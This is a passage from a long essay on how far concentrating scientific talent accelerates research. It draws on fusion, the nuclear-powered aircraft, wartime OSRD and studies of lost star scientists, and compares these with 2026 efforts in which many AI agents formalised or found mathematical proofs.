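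Physicists could also have used good theory to tell which machines were not worth building. The clearest case is the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that drives a current through the plasma, as a pinch does, but adds a much stronger magnetic field along the ring. Igor Tamm and Andrei Sakharov worked out its basis in Moscow in 1950–51. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that a tokamak had reached about 10 million degrees and held its plasma far better than rival machines. Many Western physicists doubted this until a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed the temperature in 1969. Princeton then converted its big stellarator into a tokamak.

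If someone had proved in 1951 that the tokamak was the best design, physicists might have saved most of the 17 years to 1968. Those 17 years are less than a quarter of the time since Sherwood began. Physicists have spent the other 58 years trying to make the tokamak and its competitors work well enough for a power plant.

Funding also limited the research. A 1964 government study recommended roughly doubling the American programme within five years, which would have made it as large as the Soviet one. A National Academy of Sciences panel agreed that fusion research should expand, but it also wanted "new people and ideas", because young scientists had visibly invigorated the Soviet programme. Copies of the existing staff could have run more experiments, but they would not have brought new ideas.

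### Ignition, and where fusion stands in 2026

The first experiment to release more fusion energy than it put into the fuel's container used lasers rather than a magnetic bottle. In December 2022 Livermore's National Ignition Facility fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a small capsule of fuel and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the facility was still far from producing power.

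Bishop and colleagues wrote in a 1965 review that 13 years of intensive study had found no workable alternative to magnetic confinement. Livermore physicists were already studying laser compression in secret, so the review may have left out some of what was known.

The facility took about 12 years to build, and its scientists needed another 13 to reach ignition, which they had hoped to do by 2012. Construction held up the work at first. After that, the scientists did not understand well enough how the fuel would behave in the machine. Better theorists could have helped more in this second period, provided they had enough results from real shots to correct their models.

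As of late 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity. Writing for the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), Shankland (2026) says in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that only one machine has achieved net fusion energy and that the company's tokamak, SPARC, will be next. CFS has also published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC, the power plant it plans to build later (Proctor, 2026, *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*). ITER, the world's largest tokamak, has about ten million parts and is still under construction in southern France, four decades after governments first discussed it.

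On 8 October the Canadian company General Fusion announced that it had produced plasma at roughly 12 million degrees, a "world first", according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). The Soviet tokamak had reached about the same temperature in 1968, so this was presumably a first only for General Fusion's type of machine.

For decades physicists did not know how alpha particles, which fusion produces, would affect the turbulence that drains heat from a reactor's core. New simulations unexpectedly suggest that the particles help keep the heat in, according to *The power plant players unlocking the grid* (Camp, 2026). Faster thinking and more computing power could speed up this kind of theoretical work, but physicists will still have to check the results in a machine that makes enough alpha particles.

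Money for fusion is now easier to find. Banks (2026), in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*, reports that about 70 per cent of fusion companies still expect private firms to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. One of them, Helion, plans to supply Microsoft by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). These dates deserve some caution because Bhabha's prediction of controlled fusion within two decades had failed by 1975, and especially because the companies need to attract investors.

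### The nuclear-powered aircraft

In May 1946 the US Army Air Forces hired the Fairchild company to find out whether a reactor could power an aircraft. The Air Force wanted a bomber that could fly almost any distance without refuelling. The fullest account is the *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963) by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The *Review* puts the programme's total cost at $1,040 million, more than half of what the Manhattan Project had spent by August 1945, though the dollar had lost value since then.

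The main difficulty with the nuclear-powered aircraft was weight. A reactor gives off radiation that would kill the crew without a thick, heavy shield. A ship can carry one easily, but in an aircraft a heavier shield requires more thrust, which requires a more powerful reactor, which needs more shielding. Engineers could save weight by dividing the shield between the reactor and the crew's compartment, but this exposed the rest of the aircraft to radiation, so they had to find out how well tyres, oils and electronics would survive.

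Two companies worked on competing engines. General Electric heated air by passing it straight through the reactor. This was simple, but air carries heat poorly, so the reactor and its shield had to be large. Pratt & Whitney's design used liquid metal to carry heat to the engines, which allowed a smaller reactor and a lighter shield. But nobody had used that coolant in a reactor, and the alloy the design needed was still under development.

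The engineers made progress. In January 1956 General Electric ran a jet engine on the ground using only heat from a reactor. By March 1957 a modified B-36 bomber, powered by ordinary engines, had made 47 test flights in a programme that flew a small reactor to study shielding.

### Eight objectives in nine years

The programme's goal kept changing, as GAO's list of its main objectives shows:

| Period | Objective |
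|---|---|
| April 1952 – May 1953 | Demonstrate nuclear flight |
| May 1953 – November 1954 | Applied research, with no date for a flight |
| November 1954 – December 1956 | Develop a bomber able to make a supersonic dash |
| January – March 1957 | Experimental development without a flight goal |
| April 1957 – February 1958 | Experimental development with a flight goal |
| March – October 1958 | Develop a militarily useful aircraft |
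| October 1958 – July 1959 | Develop an aircraft to stay aloft and launch missiles |
| July 1959 – March 1961 | Research leading to major reactor experiments |

In 1952 the Air Force aimed to fly a nuclear-powered aircraft within four or five years, in 1956 or 1957. By mid-1956 the date had slipped to about 1960, and in April 1957 it moved to late 1963 or 1964. In July 1960 the plan was for mid-1965, so after eight years of work the first flight was still five years away.

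Officials also caused delays that scientists could do nothing about. The Atomic Energy Commission asked the Defense Department in December 1948 whether it wanted the aircraft and did not get an answer until March 1951. Later, General Electric's trained staff waited about 18 months to begin an important set of reactor experiments, probably because the company and the commission could not agree on an indemnity clause.

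Congress and the Pentagon disagreed about what had gone wrong. In 1959 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy blamed indecision and rivalry between the services, and wanted an early flight. York, who had moved from Livermore to run research and engineering at the Pentagon, thought the rush to fly was the problem. He complained that most of the $900 million spent so far had gone on "brute force and expensive approaches" and very little on developing a high-performance reactor. The result, at least four years off, would be an aircraft that could "just barely fly".

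York's explanation fits the technical record better. The supersonic bomber had the Air Force's firm support and a definite requirement, but the government cancelled it in 1956 because the available materials would have made it too heavy and limited its supersonic range. Steadier support could well have led to a nuclear-powered flight, but probably not to a useful aircraft. The programme had also started buying buildings and airframe designs before it had a good enough reactor. York's criticism suggests that more talent might have helped in materials research, where many alloys and ceramics can be tested in parallel.

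Even a much better reactor might not have saved the aircraft. The Air Force's ballistic missile programme had begun at about the same time, and a missile could reach distant targets without a crew to protect. Ordinary aircraft were improving too. In June 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, saw considerable potential in nuclear aircraft but could not name a military requirement for one. From 1961 the Soviet Union also flew a bomber carrying a reactor that did not propel it, but never built an operational nuclear aircraft. Engineers in both countries failed to make the idea useful, which suggests that the goal was more at fault than American management.

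Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft programme on 28 March 1961. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961), he called a militarily useful aircraft "still very remote" and estimated that the first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. General Electric, which had the largest contract to lose, disputed both points, according to a news report quoted in LA Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011). More than 7,000 contractor employees were working on the programme when it closed.

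Better judgement could have saved much of the money by ending the programme sooner. However, a measure of how much research speeds up does not count the benefit of recognising that a result is not worth having.

### How choosing successes exaggerates the effect of talent

Histories of great scientific projects usually include Los Alamos and leave out the nuclear aircraft. This is selection bias, a distortion that arises when the choice of cases depends on how they turned out.

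Suppose governments gather exceptional scientists for ten projects, each of which would have taken an ordinary team 12 years. Three finish in 4 years, a speed-up of 3, and seven take the full 12, a speed-up of 1. The average speed-up is 1.6. If historians write only about the three quick projects, readers will conclude that gathering talent makes research three times as fast.

Governments also introduce a bias when they choose which programmes to start. Roosevelt, for example, approved full-scale work on the atomic bomb only after reviewers had judged it feasible. A crash programme is therefore more likely to begin when a problem already looks close to being solved. Some of the speed attributed to the scientists may be due to how ready the problem was to be solved.

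Fusion and the nuclear aircraft alone cannot correct these biases, because they were chosen for having stalled. A fair estimate would need a list of projects drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out. Comparisons within a single project are less vulnerable. For example, the punched-card crew at Los Alamos became much faster at its calculations, and that improvement would have been real even if the bomb had failed.

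## Many copies of one AI model at work on research, 2025–2026

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that language models had memorised nearly every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made a single discovery. By the summer of 2026, AI companies were setting many copies of one model to work on hard research problems, mostly in mathematics. Each copy runs as an agent, a program that plans its own steps, uses tools and can exchange messages with other agents. All the agents in such a team start with the same training, unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, who had learned different things in different places.

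Mathematics suits them because nobody has to mine ore or build a reactor, and a computer can check the results. Most of this checking uses Lean, a programming language in which each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean, or formalising it, takes people a long time. They have to fill in every step the author thought too obvious to write down, and much of the published work the proof relies on is not yet in Lean.

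### Formalising a proof that people had already found

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalise it, which people expected to take years. According to Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, dozens of Claude agents formalised the theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* dates the run to 7–17 August 2026.

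The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Lean's main library of mathematics, and proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally gave them instructions, such as finishing a particular theorem soon. His job was much like that of the Cowpuncher Committee at Los Alamos, which told people what to finish first.

The first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, reported that they succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had built with three colleagues.

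Prove2Me maps the theorems a proof needs and how they depend on each other, so that agents can decide what to prove next. It also stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, so an agent can build on a theorem that another agent has yet to prove, much as Groves's contractors started building K-25 before anyone had a barrier for it. This lets agents do in parallel much of the work they would otherwise do in sequence, at the risk that one of the unproved theorems will turn out to be false.

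Like the punched-card crew at Los Alamos, the Fermat agents allow a comparison within a single project. Dozens of copies failed until they had a shared plan. The failed attempts still supplied about 7 per cent of the substantial lines in the final proof.

If Buzzard's project had needed another three years, the agents were about a hundred times faster. This figure applies to what Ord calls grind, since the agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof and did not need his insight. Wiles had spent a year just repairing a gap that a reviewer found in 1993.

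### Finding new proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, which is one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model found the proof.

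According to company figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents solved the problem 88 hours after the first of them started, and sent 2.7 million messages in that time, or about three an hour each. Formalising the solution in Lean took another 17 hours. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about a hundred years. That does not mean the team was 10,000 times as fast as one agent, because many of them may have repeated each other's work or followed ideas that led nowhere.

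OpenAI put the cost of the effort in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The company began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had started after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem, and that OpenAI denies this. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the rumours affected the company much as Hiroshima affected Stalin, leading it to commit a great deal of money within days.

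A month later OpenAI published 722 papers with results on 372 open problems. It had given a model about 4,000 problems, and almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results took about three hours of computing each on average. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved, so the model made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems it tried and fully solved about 6 per cent.

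Each of these agents worked alone on its own problem, so running thousands of them at once produced more proofs but did not produce any one proof sooner.

The October results are less vulnerable to selection bias than most histories of great projects, because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. About nine in ten went unsolved. In August it had published only successes, from a different set of problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems for which nobody had made progress on the main result in at least a decade. Willison (2026) understood the cost to be under $2,000 for each, and pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

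One of the October papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, certain solutions of an equation, called zeros, all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. OpenAI's model proved that none lie in the outer quarter of the strip, counting both sides. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, so the proof probably took much more than three hours of computing.

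Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge of Anthropic proved the whole hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

Three of these efforts compare as follows:

| Work | Human role | Agents | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem | One researcher set priorities | Dozens, working together | 11 days |
| Solving the Navier–Stokes problem | Company mathematicians directed the agents | About 10,000, working together | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean |
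| Results on 372 open problems | Mostly one prompt per problem | Mostly one per problem | About 3 hours of computing per result |

### How much faster mathematics became

djbinder also ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The recent pace is therefore 16 times that of the best earlier year and more than 60 times the earlier average. It can't last long on this list, because at the same rate the remaining 68 problems would run out in about 13 months.

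djbinder found no support for some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the share at 21 per cent for OpenAI's October papers.

A list of famous problems is a better measure than a count of everything solved. Paul Erdős, for example, left hundreds of lesser-known problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from open to solved on the site between January 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier without anyone noticing. Such a mistake is much less likely with the best-known problems.

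djbinder's count measures how many problems people and machines resolve in a given time. It cannot give the speed-up for any one of them. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and nobody knows whether people working alone would have needed ten more years or another hundred.

Solving problems this quickly also leaves people with much to catch up on. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects mathematicians to find uses once they understand the new ideas, unless they leave that to AI as well. If mathematicians do this work themselves, the time they need to read and understand the proofs could partly determine how soon the results are put to use.

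### More copies, a better model or cheap checking

None of these projects measured the effect of adding more copies, for example by giving the same problem to one agent, then ten, then a thousand, and recording how long each team took. The closest comparison comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which describes how nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. The Navier–Stokes team was about a hundred times larger and took longer, but it worked on a different problem, so the comparison does not show whether the extra agents helped. Theories of how progress grows with the number of researchers are still based mostly on human research.

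The Navier–Stokes proof suggests that large teams of agents use more tokens per result than single agents do. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. Even at the higher figure, OpenAI could have used the same number of tokens to give 6,500 other problems to single agents. At the October success rate, they would have made progress on about 600 of them. A single agent might never have solved Navier–Stokes, though, and could hardly have done so in 88 hours.

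Better models probably made the largest difference. Companies could already run thousands of copies of a model in early 2025, but those copies did not solve famous open problems. In October 2026, one copy often needed only a few hours to solve one. OpenAI gave a "step change" in its internal model's performance as a reason for attempting the Millennium problems. More computing power also became available over the same period, so better models do not explain the whole improvement.

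The companies could use what the models produced because checking it took little effort. A hundred copies of Teller would still have needed someone else to pick out their good ideas. Lean can do much of this sorting for proofs. Experts took about two months to find the gap in Wiles's first proof, whereas formalising the Navier–Stokes solution took 17 hours. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Mathematicians still had a reason to want the rest formalised, since OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 within days.

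Lean can also help during the search. Anthropic reports that Claude formalises parts of a proof as it works and appears to use them to test its ideas. If an agent finds an error immediately, neither it nor the agents that depend on its work will spend time building on it. For a large team, this may help more than a faster check at the end.

Copies of one model might all make the same mistaken assumption, as the Soviet physicists did about reactors in 1940. One of the October results is mildly reassuring. Mathematicians wanted to know whether any procedure could decide, for every equation of a certain kind, if it has a solution in fractions. They already knew that no procedure works for whole numbers, and the obvious way to extend that result was to find a formula that defines the whole numbers among the fractions. Nobody could find one. OpenAI's model used an approach that doesn't need the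 formula to prove that no procedure works for fractions either.

A model trained on the whole literature can also apply methods from one field in another, even when specialists in the two fields rarely meet. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Bethe had proposed the weekly colloquium at Los Alamos to encourage this kind of exchange. A single agent can make the connection without a meeting if the technique is in its training data.

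The model may still have blind spots of its own. It failed to make progress on about 3,600 of the problems it tried, and more copies might fail on most of them for the same reasons. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot easily study what the failures have in common.

### AI research and other fields

If easy checking and capable models were enough, many other fields should have sped up too. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey of public records up to early August, found that some had and others had not. Discovery of software security flaws accelerated sharply. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 in the first seven months of 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Part of the increase may be due to how much money people spent looking for flaws.

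By contrast, the survey found no clear acceleration in seven long-running measures of algorithmic efficiency. In one, programmers compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. Anyone with the right hardware can check a record quickly, yet AI had made only five credited contributions, and these accounted for a small share of the progress. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at its usual rate, with only one small change credited to a language model. Being able to check results quickly was therefore not enough by itself to produce a clear acceleration, at least with the models people were using by August.

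AI companies may have made faster progress in private. Some keep their methods secret and limit how much their public models will help develop other models. But a large improvement in one part of the work can have very little effect on the whole. In 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its AlphaEvolve system had made one component of the software for training its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. That component must have taken up only about a twentieth of the time, so no improvement to it could have shortened training by more than about 5 per cent.

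An AI researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether a new method works, and a small model may not behave like a large one. Extra copies of an AI model working as researchers can suggest more methods, but they compete for the computers needed to test them. In this respect AI research is more like the fusion research of the 1960s than pure mathematics.

The US government is trying to speed up the experimental sciences with the Genesis Mission, which it has likened to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy leads the programme, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department received over 5,000 proposals, a record for it (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). By October 2026 it had chosen 297 projects, including 12 larger ones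 that share $159 million (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). The first year has produced mostly grants and partnerships, so it is too early to tell how much faster the research will go. Unlike the Manhattan Project, the programme spreads its money over many subjects, from enzymes to geothermal energy. One award will pay for a detailed computer simulation of SPARC, the tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building. The simulation may help operators choose which settings to try first, but they can't try them until the machine is finished.

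## What the cases have in common, and what larger studies add

Historians seldom counted the scientists in these programmes separately, so several of the figures for people below include other staff.

| Case | Time taken | People | What mainly set the pace | Main idea known at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American uranium research, 1939–42 | 44 months | Small university groups | A missing idea, then slow decisions | No |
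| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | 34 months | Perhaps 6,000–10,000 scientists | Factories for fissile material | Yes, except for implosion |
| Implosion effort at Los Alamos, 1944–45 | 12 months | About 800 staff | Experiments and calculations | In outline |
| German uranium project, 1939–45 | 6 years, without a reactor or bomb | Fewer than 100 | Materials and low priority | Not for a bomb |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–49 | 48 months | Scientists uncounted | Uranium and plutonium production | Yes |
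| British atomic bomb, 1947–52 | 5 years | Over 5,000 non-industrial staff | Money and skilled staff | Yes |
| American hydrogen bomb, search for a design, 1942–51 | 104 months | 8 to 35 theorists after the war | A missing idea | No |
| American hydrogen bomb, design to test, 1951–52 | 20 months | About 35 theorists, with other staff | Calculation and engineering | Yes |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb, 1946–55 | 9 years | Scientists uncounted | A missing idea, until 1954 | No |
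| Controlled fusion, since 1951 | 75 years, without a power plant | Scientists uncounted | Experiments and unstable plasma | In part |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft, 1946–61 | 15 years, without a nuclear-powered flight | Over 7,000 contractor staff at the end | Weight, materials and changing goals | Yes, but no design light enough |
| Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 | 11 days | Dozens of AI agents | Coordination | Yes |
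| Solving the Navier–Stokes problem, 2026 | 88 hours | About 10,000 AI agents | The search for a proof | No |

The projects that already had their main idea when they began finished within about five years, except for the nuclear-powered aircraft. Most of the projects that began without one took longer or failed, and the American uranium research of 1939–42 ended only with a decision to build a bomb.

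The closest comparison is between the two stages of the American hydrogen bomb, finding a design and testing it, because Los Alamos did most of the work in both, with some of the same people. The first stage took five times as long as the second. The stages were different tasks, so this ratio does not measure a speed-up. But the first stage was long even though scientists as able as Teller, Ulam, Bethe and von Neumann were all available for much of it.

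We can't tell from these cases whether gathering people helps to find ideas, because governments rarely tried it. They usually wait for a workable idea before they pay for a large programme. The programmes that had the idea therefore had more people, more money and higher priority too, and we can't separate these causes with a dozen cases. Fusion research comes closest to a large, long search for a missing method, and it is still unfinished. The Navier–Stokes agents also searched in large numbers and succeeded within days, but they could check their work on a computer.

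Gathering talent seems to have sped up research most when a project had many unsolved problems that different people could work on and test separately. Implosion was such a project, as was the hydrogen bomb after March 1951. At Hanford and in the Soviet programme, scientists spent much of the time waiting for a reactor or for uranium, and adding more scientists would not have shortened the wait.

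### Does the science have to be ready first?

A common explanation for this pattern is that a crash programme works once the basic science is in place. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people in every cognitive domain. They argue that a field reaches a "runway" when researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and can state the remaining problems clearly enough for a massively funded engineering project to solve them. Before that point, extra money does little to speed progress.

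Their reasoning depends on a problem's "surface area", their term for how easily people can divide it and work on the parts at the same time. A problem with a small surface area may need a sequence of breakthroughs, each dependent on the last, so most of the work is serial. As the theory improves, the problem breaks into parts and people can do more of the work in parallel. A government could then cut a wait of ten years or more to about three and a half, as with the Manhattan Project, or to eight at most, as with the Apollo moon programme. For a wait of exactly ten years, those are speed-ups of about 2.9 times and at least 1.25 times.

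Levin and Maas imagine that in 1932 the US government had devoted as much as 40 per cent of GDP to the military uses of nuclear physics. They think it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. They are surely right, since fission was still unknown. But the money could have paid more chemists to examine the substances Fermi's team made in 1934, and those chemists might have recognised fission well before Hahn and Strassmann did.

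Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, go further and argue that the hard scientific work was over before the project started. By 1942 the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and in their view it needed very little new science. The question of how to build a bomb was "complicated, but clear". They add that the project had an unusual concentration of experts, almost unlimited money and the fear of a German bomb, so they don't claim that the existing science was enough by itself.

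They describe the uranium bomb well but the plutonium bomb less well, because two of the project's worst surprises came from nuclear physics. Xenon shut down B Reactor, and plutonium-240 made the plutonium gun unusable less than thirteen months before the end of the war. Measuring how often plutonium-240 splits on its own may have been a small piece of physics, but the result forced Oppenheimer to reorganise his laboratory.

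Martin and Halina list the detonation of plutonium among the project's difficult problems, but count it as a technical problem rather than a scientific one. Whether implosion was science or engineering is partly a matter of words. It matters more that nobody in 1942 knew how to do it. Levin and Maas say the roadmap to the bomb became clearer in 1942, and they include the explosives for implosion in their examples of its sub-problems. Yet implosion was still a sideline at Los Alamos in the summer of 1943, and the laboratory came to depend on it only in July 1944.

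Implosion is therefore a counterexample to the strict version of the readiness thesis, because a crash programme produced some of the missing science while it was running. Ord describes the main challenges of the plutonium bomb as the conceptual and technical problems of implosion, and says that making the plutonium was comparatively simple and cheap. But the counterexample is limited, because the theorists already had the principle of implosion and the uranium gun gave the project a second route that needed no such discovery. If Bush had asked Roosevelt in 1942 to fund only an implosion bomb, the gamble would have been much bigger.

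The thesis also fails in the other direction, because some projects had the basic science in place but lacked a workable design. By 1946 physicists knew which fusion reactions they wanted and had a fission bomb to start them, but they needed five more years to find a design that would work. The engineers of the nuclear-powered aircraft understood reactors and had plenty of money, but they had no workable design either.

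One difference between implosion and the Super was that people working on implosion could find out sooner when they were wrong. Kistiakowsky's staff could set off a trial charge, study the result and try again without waiting for plutonium. The designers of the Super had no such test, and fusion researchers often had to spend years building a machine before they could run one. Quick tests help explain why a large group could solve implosion in a year, though they don't guarantee quick progress, as the slow gains in the chess program Stockfish show.

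Readiness is also much easier to recognise afterwards. People say the science was ready if a programme succeeds and call the programme premature if it fails. A fair test has to use judgements made in advance, and these have a mixed record. The American reviewers of 1941 were right about the fission bomb, but the physicists of 1946 were wrong about the Super, and the Air Force was wrong about the nuclear-powered aircraft in 1952.

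Levin and Maas recognise this danger, and their main proposal is research into how to judge readiness. They cite DARPA, the US military's research agency, which spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on what they consider a premature attempt at AGI. They are less careful in arguing that AI will probably reach a runway at some point. Their evidence is that the most comparable projects, including the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, were completed through large-scale engineering. Every project on their list succeeded, so the evidence suffers from selection bias.

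### American wartime research beyond the bomb

The Manhattan Project grew out of a much broader research effort. In 1941 Bush's National Defense Research Committee became part of a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the effort grew from a committee of eight people into an agency that paid tens of thousands of scientists through contracts with universities and companies. Its budget rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43.

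OSRD spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts, about a hundred of them for fission research. For less than a third of the cost of the Manhattan Project, it funded work on radar, rockets, penicillin, malaria and dozens of other problems. It could cover so much because it mostly paid for research and development, while the Manhattan Project also had to build and run factories. Gross and Sampat think people who call for a new Manhattan Project would often do better to study OSRD, particularly when a crisis raises many problems at once.

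The agency's largest radar laboratory was the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, usually called the Rad Lab. It employed over 4,000 people at its peak, compared with about 2,500 at Los Alamos. Its most important device, the cavity magnetron, had already been invented when the laboratory began. In September 1940 Sir Henry Tizard, who had received the Frisch–Peierls memorandum a few months earlier, led a British mission to the United States. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the mission brought the magnetron, which produced radio waves only 10 centimetres long, and the British and Americans laid out the basic research programme in three weeks.

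Before the war the United States was behind both Britain and Germany in radar. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a US defence study, attributes this partly to a lack of central direction. It also finds that the German radar effort was held back by too many competing agencies that communicated poorly. The Uranverein had the same problem, so German radar is some evidence that it did not depend on Heisenberg or on anything peculiar to uranium.

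The Rad Lab fits the readiness thesis well, but it can't show how much time gathering the physicists saved, because nobody ran a smaller American laboratory with the same magnetron. Radar also suited quick work, since engineers could build a set and test it without first making a new element. Bush supported the thesis in 1945, arguing that OSRD's work had depended on existing basic knowledge, but he was also asking the government to pay for more basic research, so he had a reason to stress the point. Gross and Sampat warn that many first-hand accounts of OSRD come from people with policies to promote.

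In a later paper, *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used records of all the inventions that OSRD had funded to measure how the agency's spending affected American invention. They found that the spending created technology clusters across the country, with more high-tech companies and jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. These benefits are large, but they concern how much people in those places invented after the war. They would have been just as large if the Rad Lab had finished its radar sets a year later and the same people had then stayed on.

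### Losing and gaining exceptional colleagues

Economists have tried to measure what an outstanding scientist adds to the work of others. This is hard because good scientists choose to work with each other, so an outstanding scientist's colleagues might have done well anyway. Researchers therefore look for events that removed or moved scientists for reasons unrelated to their colleagues' work.

The Nazi dismissals were such an event. A law of April 1933 forced most Jewish scientists out of German universities. Some departments lost many of their best people, while others lost almost no one. The economist Fabian Waldinger followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained, using a record of all scientists at German universities from 1925 to 1938. *Peer effects in science* (2011) reports no evidence that losing local colleagues, even very good ones, made them less productive.

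The departments themselves did much worse. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compares the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings and equipment to wartime bombing. Losing 10 per cent of a department's human capital, meaning its scientists and their abilities, reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies), and the effect lasted. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

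These findings can both be true if the departments lost the work of the people who left and then failed to attract equally good replacements. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, summarise Waldinger's earlier research this way and add that the dismissals also harmed PhD students. The result fits Ord's view that elite scientists were harder to obtain than money, but it fits less well with the history of Oak Ridge and Hanford, where scientists had to wait for buildings and equipment. A university can replace a bombed laboratory with a similar one, but in 1943 nobody had yet built a plant like K-25.

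Sudden deaths provide a second test. From a group of 10,349 elite American life scientists, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identifies 112 who died suddenly while still active in research. They had an average of 47 co-authors each. The paper compares these co-authors with similar co-authors of stars who were still alive. After the death, the co-authors' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

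The fall was steepest among co-authors whose research was closest in subject to the dead scientist's. Co-authors of stars who were well connected to the main funding agency lost no more than others did. Azoulay and colleagues therefore think the co-authors had lost a source of ideas rather than a patron. They also found that working on similar subjects mattered more than working in the same place, which may explain why Waldinger found no effect among colleagues at the same university.

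At Los Alamos people were close in both senses, and Waldinger's result is not evidence against bringing them together. The professors he studied mostly worked on their own problems, so they did not have to wait for their colleagues' results. Scientists who depend on each other's results every day might gain far more from working in the same place. Still, an effect of 5 to 8 per cent is small compared with the influence that participants credited to Oppenheimer or von Neumann. Either those two were unusual even among leading scientists, or participants remembered their inspiration as more valuable than it was.

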